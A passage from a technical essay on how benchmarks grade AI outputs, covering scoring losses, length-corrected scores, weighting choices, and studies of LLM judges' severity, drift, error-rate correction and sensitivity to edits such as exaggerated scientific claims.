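Losses of this kind also depend on how a model uses the scale. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a model that judges 80% of critiques correctly when every human rating is 0 or 1. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0 and 1, its average squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.16, although its judgements are the same. They therefore also used a ranking measure, which compares two critiques of the same text and uses only the order of the model's overall scores. If the human ratings are 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses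 the order has a loss of 0.02, and one that scores the critiques equally has a loss of 0.01. The loss is much larger when a model reverses two critiques that the human rated far apart.

GPT-5 came first under both measures, but other models' positions changed a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12th of 42 models on the ranking measure and 24th of 29 on the weighted loss, while GPT-5 nano went from 29th to 11th. The two lists cover different sets of models and critiques, so the positions are not strictly comparable, but the order of these two models clearly reversed. The ranking measure is more relevant to a developer who wants to pick the best of several critiques, and the weighted loss to one who wants a score of 0.9 to mean what an expert means by it.

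The Conceptual Reasoning Index uses neither measure. Its LMCA score is a correlation of overall ratings, so rating every critique 0.2 too high would not lower a model's score. The index excludes the scores for the other six dimensions.

### Correcting a score for length

*MoReBench* has two versions of its total. The regular score is the plain weighted sum, which gives longer responses more chances to earn points. The "Hard" score adjusts for this by dividing by length, with 1,000 characters as the reference:

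Hard score = regular score × 1,000 / average length in characters

A model that scores 60 with an average of 2,000 characters ends up with 30 and ranks below a model that scores 40 with an average of 1,000. The stated aim is to reward reasoning that is comprehensive and concise.

Dividing by length assumes that a response twice as long should earn twice as much credit. That standard is hard to meet, because a good writer makes the most important points first and the number of criteria is limited. Suppose a model earns 45 points in its first 1,000 characters and another 25 in the next 1,000. Its Hard score would drop from 45 to 35 because it continued, even if the later points would change somebody's decision. A 250-character response that earned only 15 points would score higher than either version, at 60.

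The benchmark mainly grades models' written reasoning, but some companies publish only a summary of it. A summary may omit points that the model considered, which lowers the regular score, but it is also shorter, which raises the Hard score. A model's position could therefore partly reflect whether its maker publishes the full reasoning.

The correction in effect adds brevity as another dimension, with a fixed and rather high weight. Benchmark makers who want to limit the advantage of long answers could give every model the same length limit, or publish the regular score next to the average length so that readers can decide whether the extra 25 points are worth another 1,000 characters.

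### Finding out which comparisons survive

Since no single set of weights is correct, the makers can calculate the ranking under every set that a reasonable user might choose. They should settle the range before they see the results, for instance by asking officials how many points of depth they would trade for a point of accuracy. Suppose the answers put the weight on accuracy between 40% and 60%, and the benchmark includes two more systems:

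| System | Accuracy | Depth | 40/60 | 50/50 | 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

C ranks first and D last throughout the range of weights, but the order of A and B depends on the weights. The makers can report this instead of giving A and B separate ranks. C beats B and D on both dimensions, so it would stay ahead of them under any positive weights. C could lose its lead over A, however, if accuracy had enough weight. If one system is ahead by a points on accuracy and behind by d points on depth, the two tie when the weight on accuracy is d / (a + d). A is 2 points ahead of C on accuracy and 4 behind on depth, so A would overtake C if accuracy had more than two-thirds of the total weight.

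With three or more dimensions, there are too many combinations of weights to list, but the makers only need to check the extreme ones. The gap between two weighted averages changes linearly with the weights, so if C leads A at every corner of the permitted range, C also leads everywhere inside it.

The makers should also check whether the gaps between scores could be due to chance. C leads A across the whole range of weights, and at 60/40, one end of that range, the lead is 0.4 points. If that gap has a standard error of 0.2, its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the lead at 60/40 is barely distinguishable from chance.

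They can also multiply the scores, which gives C 49, B 36, A 27 and D 20 and leaves C first and D last. Or they can require at least 4 on each dimension, which excludes A but not D. A is better than D under every average in the table, but not for a city that insists on some depth.

Knowing how people will use a system can narrow the range of weights. Artificial Analysis' *能力指数の方法論*, a methodology page in Japanese, describes separate indices for occupations, with each ability weighted by how often it comes up in the work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to business knowledge and 20% to reasoning. Such weights are easier to defend than a guess, but frequency is not the same as importance. An accountant may rarely have to spot a fraud, but missing one could matter more than a year of routine work.

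Statistical models offer another way to avoid choosing weights by hand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the pattern of results. This works well for putting models on one scale when they were tested on different benchmarks. But the data can only show which results tend to go together. A city still has to decide for itself whether three points of depth are worth three of accuracy.

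The Conceptual Reasoning Index would benefit from the same check. Suppose one leading model is 3 points ahead of another on LMCA, 6 points behind on ACCoRD and tied on DTBench. It leads by 0.6 points overall if the weights are 60/20/20, but trails by 0.3 if they are 50/30/20, which is no harder to justify.

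## Measuring the grader's errors

The comparisons of weights assumed that the scores were right. At 60/40, system C led system A by only 0.4 points, so a grader that scored A's memos half a point too low on both dimensions could have produced that lead by itself. Benchmark makers can audit the grader for such errors by changing one part of the grading at a time and checking how the scores change.

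### Designing the audit

| What the makers do | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Compare the judge's scores with gold labels on a sample of memos | How far the judge departs from the labels, and in which direction |
| Have other judges score the same memos | Differences in severity, and disagreements about particular memos |
| Reword the instructions but keep the judge and the memos | The effect of the wording |
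| Run the same judge again with the same prompt | Random variation between runs |
| Rescore a fixed set of old memos every month | Changes in the judge over time, called drift |

Suppose the judge gives the bus memo 7 for depth in all three runs. The same judge gives it 6 when the makers reword the prompt, a second judge gives it 5, and a panel of experts gives it 4. If the makers had only repeated the grading, they would have felt sure of the 7. Only the comparison with the experts' gold labels suggests that all the judges' scores are too high, because the other checks compare judges with themselves or with one another.

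Regrading the old memos helps show why scores changed. If this month's systems score half a point higher than last month's, either the systems have improved or the judge has become more lenient. The old memos haven't changed, so a clear rise in their scores must come from the judge.

### Twelve judges, the same essays

Sunkavalli ran most of this audit in August 2026, and fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve LLM judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays by school students. Each judge scored each essay three times. All the calls in the study cost about $460.

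The judges differed in severity. On the Portuguese essays, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored an average of 30 points above the human scores, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an average of 189 points below them. Yet all twelve judges' scores had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not measure severity, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would have seen almost no difference between Llama (0.50) and Sonnet (0.53).

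The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual markers. Sonnet's harshness may therefore be less than 189 points by a proper standard. The 219-point spread among the judges doesn't depend on the human scores. On the English essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will spread further than two, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much after adjusting for this.

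Differences in the judges' severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Portuguese scores. Another 14.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, which no fixed adjustment to a judge's scores can remove. The order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed much the same when Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese instructions (a rank correlation of 0.89), but it changed considerably with a paraphrase of the English instructions (0.56).

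A judge's severity may also depend on how good the essay is. The judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. Chance exaggerates this pattern, since some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a person underrated them. The English essays allowed a fairer test, using one rater's scores to sort the essays and the other's as the standard. The judges still graded weak essays more leniently than strong ones on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and on the fourth the pattern reversed.

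### Repeating the grading

Repeated runs made the scores stable. Nine judges reached the usual standard of reliability (0.80) with a single run, and the other three with two. But the stable scores were no more accurate. On the English essays, Sunkavalli had predicted that the best judge would agree with one trained rater as closely as the other trained rater did. It did so on only one of the four sets.

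Across the judges, repeated scores for the same Portuguese essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging nine runs would cut that to about 14, but Sonnet's average gap of 189 points would not change. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero makes a judge look more reliable without making its scores more accurate.

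### When the judge changes

The study compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed by more than chance in all five.

| Change of judge | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' average score would have fallen by 133 points even though their writing was no worse. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next, so the direction of the change is hard to predict. All the judges ran on one company's platform, so some of the change could come from the software that serves the models.

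Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five pairs, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same. Rescoring old essays is still a more efficient way to detect a change in severity than tracking agreement, and it also shows the direction and size of the change. Rescoring 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. If, for example, the change varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 60 points, the standard error is about 13 points with 20 essays and 6 points with 100. A standard error of 13 points is too large to detect a 19-point shift.

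During the study, the platform also withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's. Benchmark makers who keep every response can at least rescore them all with a replacement judge.

### Calibrating the scores

The obvious way to correct for a judge's severity is to have people score some of the essays and shift the judge's scores by the average difference. With 100 of these anchor essays, the judges' typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. With only ten, it fell to 167. A correction that also stretched or compressed the scale reduced the error to 154, while a more flexible one reduced it only to 178 because it fitted chance patterns in the sample.

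Before calibration, with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against their human scores. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of its decisions were still wrong, so none of these judges should decide alone who passes.

The error that remains after calibration is mostly poor discrimination between essays. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports the same limit for a cheap judge calibrated against a stronger one. The correction removed the cheap judge's generosity but could not add detail that its scores lacked. On verbosity, the cheap judge's scores carried almost no information about the stronger judge's.

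Severity matters less for rankings if it affects every system equally. In *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a Meta benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, five judges differed in average leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points but ranked the tested models almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). The paper fits a separate severity term for each judge so that their scores can be put on one scale. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, stricter judges passed fewer answers at a fixed pass mark, but every judge ranked the systems in the same order. GIM's problems have definite answers, however, and judges may agree less on questions that don't, such as which policy memo is deeper.

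Sunkavalli tested whether adjusting for severity changes which judge agrees best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking, but chance could easily have produced even the largest swap. The test could detect only large changes, so smaller ones remain possible.

### A comparison that reversed

Sunkavalli also asked whether judges show more halo than trained human raters. The preregistered comparison suggested that they do. After a statistical model removed overall quality, the remaining relationship between sub-scores averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the human raters. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the human raters had scored English essays on other traits.

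Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits, and the result reversed. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set of essays, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on another, where the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. The human raters' figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 in the earlier analysis, and they changed only because the model included a different set of graders, not because the raters' scores had changed. Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the first result and treats the question as unresolved. Comparisons of halo between studies that use different rubrics or models therefore show very little. The finding that separate calls reduce halo is more reliable, because it comes from comparing the same judges on the same essays.

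### A coefficient that describes the responses

A statistic that needs only the judge's own scores avoids the expense of gold labels, but it can mislead, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each question with a checklist of ten elements. Because Zhu chose which elements went into each answer, the gold labels contain no errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then judged whether each element was present.

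Zhu calculated KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency for yes-or-no items, on the 180 answers with readable verdicts. It came to 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold labels. Many researchers would read 0.52 as a sign of a poor judge, but a judge that never made a mistake would have scored the same. The formula shows why:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

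K is the number of elements, pⱼ is the share of answers that contain element j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. In the gold labels, each of the ten elements appears in about 55% of answers, so the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 2.48. The variance of the totals is 4.67. The coefficient is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.48/4.67), or about 0.52. It can be high only if some answers score much higher than others. If every answer had the same chance of containing each element, the variance of the totals would be about 2.48 and the coefficient would be about 0, even with perfect grading.

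In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at the measured 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a reliability coefficient, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate could get the same KR-20 as one with a 10% error rate if the answers it graded varied more in quality.

The close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 is partly a coincidence. Errors scattered at random would have lowered the judge's figure to about 0.47, but this judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which pushed the figure back up. So judge errors can move KR-20 in either direction. Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the gold labels as well, to show what its value would be if the judge had made no errors on the same responses.

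This weakens studies that treat internal consistency as a measure of judge quality. Feuer and colleagues compared four judges on Arena-Hard Auto partly by Cronbach's alpha, a more general version of KR-20. All four judges used the same benchmark, which removes the effect of the responses, but a judge with clustered errors could still get a higher alpha than a more accurate one. Zhu also criticises a study by Choi and colleagues, which varies the prompt but takes a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. A model that falls below this threshold could pass on a more varied set of responses. These are only two papers, and Zhu makes no claim about the field as a whole.

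Benchmark makers without gold labels can still learn something about the judge by rewording its instructions several times and measuring how much the scores change, though three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. Repeated runs with the same instructions don't measure the effect of wording. In an earlier pilot, Zhu's judge gave each of 20 answers the same score on two runs, but its scores could still have changed under different wording.

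### Correcting for known error rates

With gold labels, Zhu could measure the errors directly. The judge accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Over all 210 answers, 54.5% of the elements were present. At those error rates, the judge would report:

0.545 × 0.999 + 0.455 × 0.104 = 0.592

The answers would seem to contain 59.2% of the elements, almost 5 points too many. If we know the error rates, we can run the calculation backwards. Let f be the share of absent elements that the judge accepts and r the share of present elements that it rejects:

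true rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − r − f)

The corrected value here is (0.592 − 0.104) / 0.895, or 0.545. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with error rates estimated from a labelled sample.

The corrected figure is uncertain because the error rates are estimates. Zhu's 95% interval for f runs from 5.5% to 15.5%, so the reported 59.2% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 57% down to 52%. Missing verdicts add more uncertainty. Haiku's output was unreadable for 30 of the 210 answers, and counting all 30 as errors would raise the overall error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%.

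Weak judges make the problem worse. If a judge accepts 40% of absent elements and rejects 40% of present ones, the correction divides by only 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes five points in the corrected one. The correction also can't help when a judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions for customers, describes a batch in which the judge reported no failures. Either the agent made no mistakes or the judge missed them, and only human labels can show which.

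### When error rates differ between systems

Suppose the answers from systems A and B both contain 54.5% of the elements. The judge wrongly accepts 10.4% of the elements that A leaves out, but 20% of those that B leaves out, because B writes plausible sentences on the same topics. The judge's scores are therefore 59.2% for A and 63.5% for B. If the benchmark's makers correct both scores using error rates measured on A's answers, they get the right figure for A but 59.4% for B. The correction increases B's false lead from 4.4 to 4.9 points.

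The correction increases the false lead because it divides everything by 0.895, including the part that comes from B's different error rate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) proves that, in general, when two versions of an agent are compared, the remaining error equals the distortion from the changed error rates divided by the correction's denominator. With a denominator of 0.5, a distortion of 4 points would become an error of 8 points.

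Researchers often have to assume that a grader's error rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates a model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of items, applies them to 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

Data from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, suggest that the assumption can fail. Autorubric is an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics. They used it to have two judges check reports from three research agents against 931 criteria, and calculated the weighted share of criteria that each agent met:

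| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 3.9 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% | 15.1 |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% | 11.8 |

If each judge had the same error rates for all three agents, its scores would rise in a straight line with the true rates, so the two judges' scores plotted against each other would also lie on a straight line. On a line through the first and last agents, Gemini 3 Flash's score for OpenAI's agent would be about 69%, but it was 77%. Each average has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance could explain some of the gap, but applying the same correction to a judge's scores for all three agents still looks risky.

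A safer method is to have people label some responses from every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator that can work this way. In its simplest form, it starts with the rate that people find in the labelled sample, adds the judge's rate on the unlabelled responses, and subtracts the judge's rate on the labelled sample. Suppose people find 55% of the elements in B's labelled answers, and the judge's rate is 64% for those answers and 63% for B's other answers. The estimate for B is 55 + (63 − 64), or 54%. The makers need new labels for each system, but they no longer have to assume that the judge's errors are the same for all systems.

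### Checking rubric items in agents' work

Haiku had to find sentences in short answers, but judges often have to check much longer work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench to test how well they do this. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one AI-written output with one rubric requirement and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and coding agents' logs, which average about 49,400.

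About 83% of the coding requirements are met, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet requirements, which would give that judge 50%. The best judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on research reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 on coding logs (89.4%). The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, respectively.

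The human coding average combines two quite different groups, which makes the best judges look almost equal to people. The hired annotators scored 94.8%, more than 5 points above the best judge, while the internal group scored 86.2%. Both groups also had an advantage, because the gold labels came from settling disagreements between the two groups.

Changing the procedure greatly affected some judges. An instruction to be strict raised the coding score of Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger Chinese model, by 9.2. When the judges had to check four or five coding requirements in one call, all the tested models did worse, often by more than 10 points. These experiments used only a fifth of the items, which probably included about 30 unmet coding requirements, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, benchmark designers who want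 to save money by checking several requirements per call should first test how this affects accuracy.

Taking a majority vote of several runs helped most judge models slightly, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Voting only helps when the judge is right more often than not. If each run has a 30% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 22% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding requirements, and its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

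The three leading judges mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of only 16% of errors on research reports and 21% on coding logs. A panel of different models may therefore help more here than repeated runs of one model, although models' errors were much more alike in some of the earlier studies. The scores apply only to requirements that people could settle from the text. Peng and colleagues removed those that depended on subjective preference, so the results are relevant to whether a memo states last year's fare revenue, but not to whether its analysis is deep.

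### Failures on particular criteria

A judge can be accurate on average and still grade one criterion badly. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found larger differences between criteria when Gemini 3 Flash graded university chemistry answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. The model agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after it saw five graded examples. In a separate run, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.93 on one criterion to −0.385 on another, which is worse than chance.

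The judge and the human graders disagreed most on whether a student "partially explains" a relationship between two kinds of energy. The judge often gave credit where the human graders had not. A separate criterion, worth twice as much, covers a full explanation. The human graders may have ticked only one of the two, while the judge reasonably took a full explanation to satisfy both. If so, the makers should reword the criterion rather than replace the judge.

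On another criterion, the judge was right 93% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was 0 because nearly every student had met it. The sample contained too few failures to show whether the judge could detect them.

Rao and Callison-Burch also built CHARM-100, a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations with labels on six criteria. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash matched the label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On the four graded scales, such as helpfulness, it matched the label exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. For length, it recognised 70% of the responses labelled too brief but only 2 of the 14 labelled too verbose (14%). Its overall accuracy on length was 81%, so someone who saw only that figure would not know that it missed most of the verbose responses.

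### Errors in the gold labels

Errors in gold labels limit what agreement with them can show about a judge's accuracy. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels in CHARM-100. A second round of labelling on 50 of the conversations agreed with the original labels at 0.69 on average, corrected for chance. On factual accuracy, agreement with the original labels was 0.62 for the second round and 0.64 for the judge, so the judge's remaining disagreements could as easily come from errors in the labels as from errors by the judge. On how natural the responses sounded, agreement was 0.87 for the second round and only 0.72 for the judge, which is better evidence of errors by the judge.

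Faulty gold labels can also make the error-rate correction harmful. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes and reports that 54.5% of the elements are present. The labellers wrongly mark 10% of the absent elements as present, so they label 59% of all elements as present. Measured against those labels, the judge seems to reject 7.7% of the elements that are present. The correction then changes the judge's accurate 54.5% to 0.545 / (1 − 0.077), or 59%, which repeats the labellers' error.

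With Zhu's answers, anyone could find the mistake by checking the record of which elements went into each answer. No such record exists for the depth of a policy memo, so benchmark makers who calibrate a judge against expert ratings should describe the result as an estimate of the ratings those experts would have given.

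## Testing what makes a score change

Nobody can look up how deep a policy memo is, but people often know how an edit should change its depth score. Deleting the paragraph on how a city would replace its lost fare revenue should lower the score, while only rewording that paragraph should leave it the same. Benchmark makers can therefore test a grader on pairs of texts that differ in one known way, without deciding what score either text deserves.

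### Two halves of the test

Chen and colleagues define two measures for this test. Invariance (S) is the share of quality-preserving edits after which the grader's verdict stays the same. Sensitivity (R) is the share of quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

A useless grader can get a perfect result on either sensitivity or invariance alone. A grader that gives every memo a 7 has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, because no edit changes its scores. A grader that changes its score whenever any character changes has a sensitivity of 1 and an invariance of 0. Averaging sensitivity and invariance would give both graders 0.5.

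If a grader can't tell the two kinds of edit apart, it changes its verdict equally often after both, so R = 1 − S. The difference R − (1 − S) is therefore 0 for both useless graders and 1 for a perfect one. It separates these extremes, although Chen and colleagues argue that no single number can separate valid graders from broken ones. However, it doesn't show whether S, R or both are low. A grader with S = 0.95 and R = 0.35 gets 0.30, and so does one with 0.65 on both, so benchmark makers should report S and R separately.

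*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLM judges lower the score for errors and leave it unchanged for edits that deserve no penalty. It predates the work of Chen and colleagues, who also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the sensitivity of judges before. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues put errors of 22 kinds into 1,884 answers and made 516 edits that deserved no penalty. On average, the five judges missed more than half of the errors. Some judges described an error in their explanation without lowering the score.

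### Exaggerated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether language models acting as judges notice when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. One language model edited the sentences, and a model from another family checked that the facts had not changed. Three people then read each original sentence and its edited version without knowing which was which, and said which one, if either, went beyond the evidence. The judges came from different model families than the editor and the checker.

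People made the final decision about each edit because different models can miss the same problems. In an earlier version of the study, the checking model had to agree that an edit exaggerated the claim. It rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more forceful. Each time, it identified the change but classed it as unimportant. Keeping only the edits that a model counted as exaggerations would have made the judges look more sensitive than they were.

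Three annotators each labelled all 478 pairs, and any two annotators agreed on an average of 85% of them. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to exaggerate a claim, but only 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged. Agreement on two of the five kinds of harmless edit, padding and elaboration, fell below the 75% minimum the researchers had set in advance. At first, the editing model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. A filter removed most of these, but one annotator still thought more precise descriptions changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. The final invariance test therefore covers formatting, register and word order, but not length, which is probably the bias that benchmark makers worry about most.

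Each judge graded the sentences, and Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off that turned its grades into verdicts. A low cut-off makes a judge change its verdict over small differences, which raises sensitivity and lowers invariance. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers used cut-offs at which each judge had an invariance of at least 0.90.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Same grade when repeated |
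|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 97% |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the harmless edits and 31.9% of the exaggerations, so they respond to exaggeration but miss about two-thirds of it. The judges that were most consistent after harmless edits were also among the least sensitive to exaggeration. Someone who chose a judge for its consistency alone might have picked Llama 4 Scout, which missed more than 90% of the exaggerations.

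All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. Coarse grading could also explain some of the insensitivity. GLM-4.7-Flash's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs, so it may have detected changes that its grades couldn't show. Random variation is a smaller concern. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave a different grade when it regraded the same sentence, but its verdict changed after only 8.3% of the harmless edits, so noise can't account for most of its 56.1%.

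### Scope and strength

A sentence can exaggerate by covering more cases, which Chen and colleagues call scope, or by committing more firmly to the same cases, which they call strength (unrelated to the strength of a critique in LMCA). They start with "The method may improve performance in this basin" and exaggerate its scope as "the method improves performance in all basins" and its strength as "the method substantially and consistently improves performance". Each example changes both scope and strength, since the first also drops "may" and the second also drops "in this basin". Changing only the scope would give "the method may improve performance in all basins", and changing only the strength would give "the method improves performance in this basin". In the experiment, the checking model was supposed to reject edits that changed both.

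The judges' average sensitivity was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits, a difference of 0.121. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, although Llama 4 Scout's difference was only 0.003. Before collecting the data, Chen and colleagues predicted a difference of 0.33 and said they would treat anything below 0.10 as a refutation. The observed difference was above that threshold, but its 95% interval runs from 0.052 to 0.189, so the true difference could be below it.

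The division between scope and strength is also not very sharp. Judges noticed 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as from "some" to "all", and only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". But they noticed 37.9% of the strength edits that deleted the conditions of an observation and only 29.9% of the scope edits that widened the population. A different grouping, which the researchers tried afterwards, fitted the results slightly better. The paper's abstract also says that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a writer is told to be accurate, but the experiments section says that this was "Not measured here".

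The study's main limit is that it tests only one construct, overclaiming. Overclaiming suits this method because a single word can change how much a sentence claims, and readers mostly agree about the effect. A judge that misses a deleted "may" might or might not detect that a memo leaves out the cost of a policy, and only a test with edits to depth would show which. The study also covers four domains but doesn't name them or report separate results for each.

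### Labels that a grader can match without judging quality

Such experiments are needed even when a grader agrees with human labels. If the better texts in a labelled set also look different, a grader can match the labels without judging quality. In JudgmentBench, for example, a grader could have recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly by always choosing the longer document.

Chen and colleagues looked for this problem in five public label sets. They trained simple statistical models on only surface features of the responses, such as length, punctuation, the number of hedging words and short strings of characters. Four of the sets contain pairs of responses, with one labelled as better. The models picked that response in 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, where people had voted on chatbots' answers. The fifth set,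 HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses, and the models predicted those ratings little better than chance.

Guessing matches half the labels on average, so a predictor that could determine the label for about 35% of the pairs and guessed the rest would score 67.4%. This result doesn't show that the human votes were wrong, since longer answers may be more complete. Chen and colleagues had expected human votes to be harder to predict from surface features than labels that come from how a pair was built. They leave open whether their reasoning was incomplete or people's preferences on this task are mostly about length.

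They recommend reporting a label set's validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − surface-only agreement with the labels

Suppose a second expert agrees with the memo benchmark's labels on 80% of pairs, and a surface-only predictor, which cannot follow an argument, agrees on 67%. The validation power is the difference, 13 percentage points. A judge that agrees on 75% would look almost as good as the expert, but it would be only 8 points ahead of the surface-only predictor.

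Controlling for length can reverse a bias instead of removing it. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's makers tried to stop models from succeeding by choosing long answers, and required the better response in a pair to be no longer than the worse one. The better response is still longer in 40.3% of the released pairs, so the requirement evidently didn't hold everywhere, but always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. If the better response were longer in half the pairs, neither always choosing the longer response nor always choosing the shorter one would give an advantage. RM-Bench's makers went further and combined every pair with three levels of style, which may be why the surface-only predictor did worst on RM-Bench.

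The wording of the grading criteria can also predict a judge's verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts from the rubric's wording alone, and it did better than chance. This could be because some criteria are easier to meet than others, so they also gave the judge pairs of responses to the same medical conversation, one written to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and another small model wrote the responses, so some pairs may not have differed as intended.

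### Who wrote the critique

LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical critiques, has a similar weakness, which Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Authorship, length and quality are therefore correlated, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well on the dataset by picking up on these differences. About half the critiques in the 2025 version were model-written. Suppose 80% of those and 40% of the human-written ones are weak. A grader could then be right 70% of the time without evaluating any arguments, by calling every model-written critique weak and every human-written one strong.

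The experiment in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* began with a judge, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B, that made the opposite mistake. Before training, it rated critiques that an expert had given 0.1 or less. It gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques and 10% of the 42 human-written ones. Its average scores were 0.72 and 0.62 respectively, so it greatly overrated both groups. The gap between 29% and 10% is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 34 percentage points, and comes from a single split of the data.

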